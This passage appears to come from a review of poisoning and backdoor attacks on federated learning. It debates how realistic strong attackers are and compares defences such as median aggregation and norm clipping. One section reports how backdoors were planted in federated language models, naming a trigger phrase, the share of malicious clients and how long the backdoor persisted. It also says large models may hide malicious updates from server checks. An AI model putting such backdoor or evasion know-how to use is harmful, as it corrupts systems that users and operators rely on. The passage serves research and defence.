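Other researchers object that the attackers in these tests are too strong. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues questioned whether anyone could attack a real system on the scale that most papers assume. In a system with a million clients, an attacker with a 20% share would have to control 200,000 devices. As Mouri and colleagues summarise the argument, coordinating so many devices would be too expensive and too likely to be detected, so plain averaging is enough to protect real deployments.

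Khan and colleagues, including Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, found some support for this. They trained a language model on posts by about 300,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and sampled 50 users per round. Under plain averaging, the attack seriously damaged the model when 20% of users were malicious but had no effect when fewer than 2% were. The 2022 study found some damage on other datasets with as few as 0.01% of clients malicious, so the safe share depends on the task.

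By this standard, even benchmarks designed to be realistic assume many malicious clients. *BackFed* makes 10% of clients malicious, which means more than 8,000 people's devices in its Reddit dataset.

Mouri and colleagues reply that malware can infect many devices and leave each to act alone, so the attacker doesn't need to coordinate them. This addresses the objection about coordination, but not the one about the number of malicious clients. Their main experiments still assume that 20% of clients are malicious, although on MNIST 5% was enough to break several defences, including their version of FLAME.

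A more general reply is that worst-case tests are meant to be strong, because a designer can't know who will attack, and a defence that survives an unrealistically powerful attacker should survive a weaker one. Fenaux's group gave this reason for letting their attacker see every honest update. Khan and colleagues accept both points and recommend testing with large, realistic populations and with attacks tailored to the defence.

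The objection is strongest for untargeted attacks on systems with millions of phones, where the attacker needs a noticeable share of the clients in most rounds. It is weaker for backdoors, since Bagdasaryan's group planted one with a single client in a single round. It is also weaker when the clients are organisations, because one compromised hospital in a group of 20 is 5% of the clients.

Realism also matters because defences can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. In *BackFed*, replacing the average with a coordinate-wise median lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 54.1% with no attacker present, while clipping left it at 73.3%. An operator who expects very few malicious clients may reasonably prefer clipping to a rule designed for 20% malicious clients.

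### Evidence from language models

Most of this evidence concerns small image classifiers, but *BackFed* includes two language tasks. In one, clients fine-tune ALBERT, a compact pre-trained language model, to classify tweets as positive or negative. In the other, they train a small network to predict the next word in Reddit comments, and the attackers train it to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious".

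Malicious clients made up 10% of the population, poisoned all of their data and scaled up their updates for 200 rounds. Both backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, and still did when training ended, 200 rounds after the attack stopped. ALBERT's ordinary accuracy dropped by more than three points when the attack began, then gradually recovered.

The server used no defence in these experiments, so they show that the models are vulnerable but not which stages would protect them. In image experiments, norm clipping completely stopped a one-off attack that used scaled updates, and it might well have weakened this attack too. Removing the backdoor afterwards looks harder, because 200 rounds of mostly honest training had barely affected it.

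The Stack Overflow experiment by Khan and colleagues also used a small language model, but it tested an untargeted attack on plain averaging. For large language models, Yue and colleagues point to *FedSecurity*, a 2024 benchmark of attacks and defences. A large model has far more parameters in which to hide a small shift. If clients fine-tune only some of them, the thresholds for update length and angle that a server calibrated on image classifiers may no longer separate honest updates from malicious ones.
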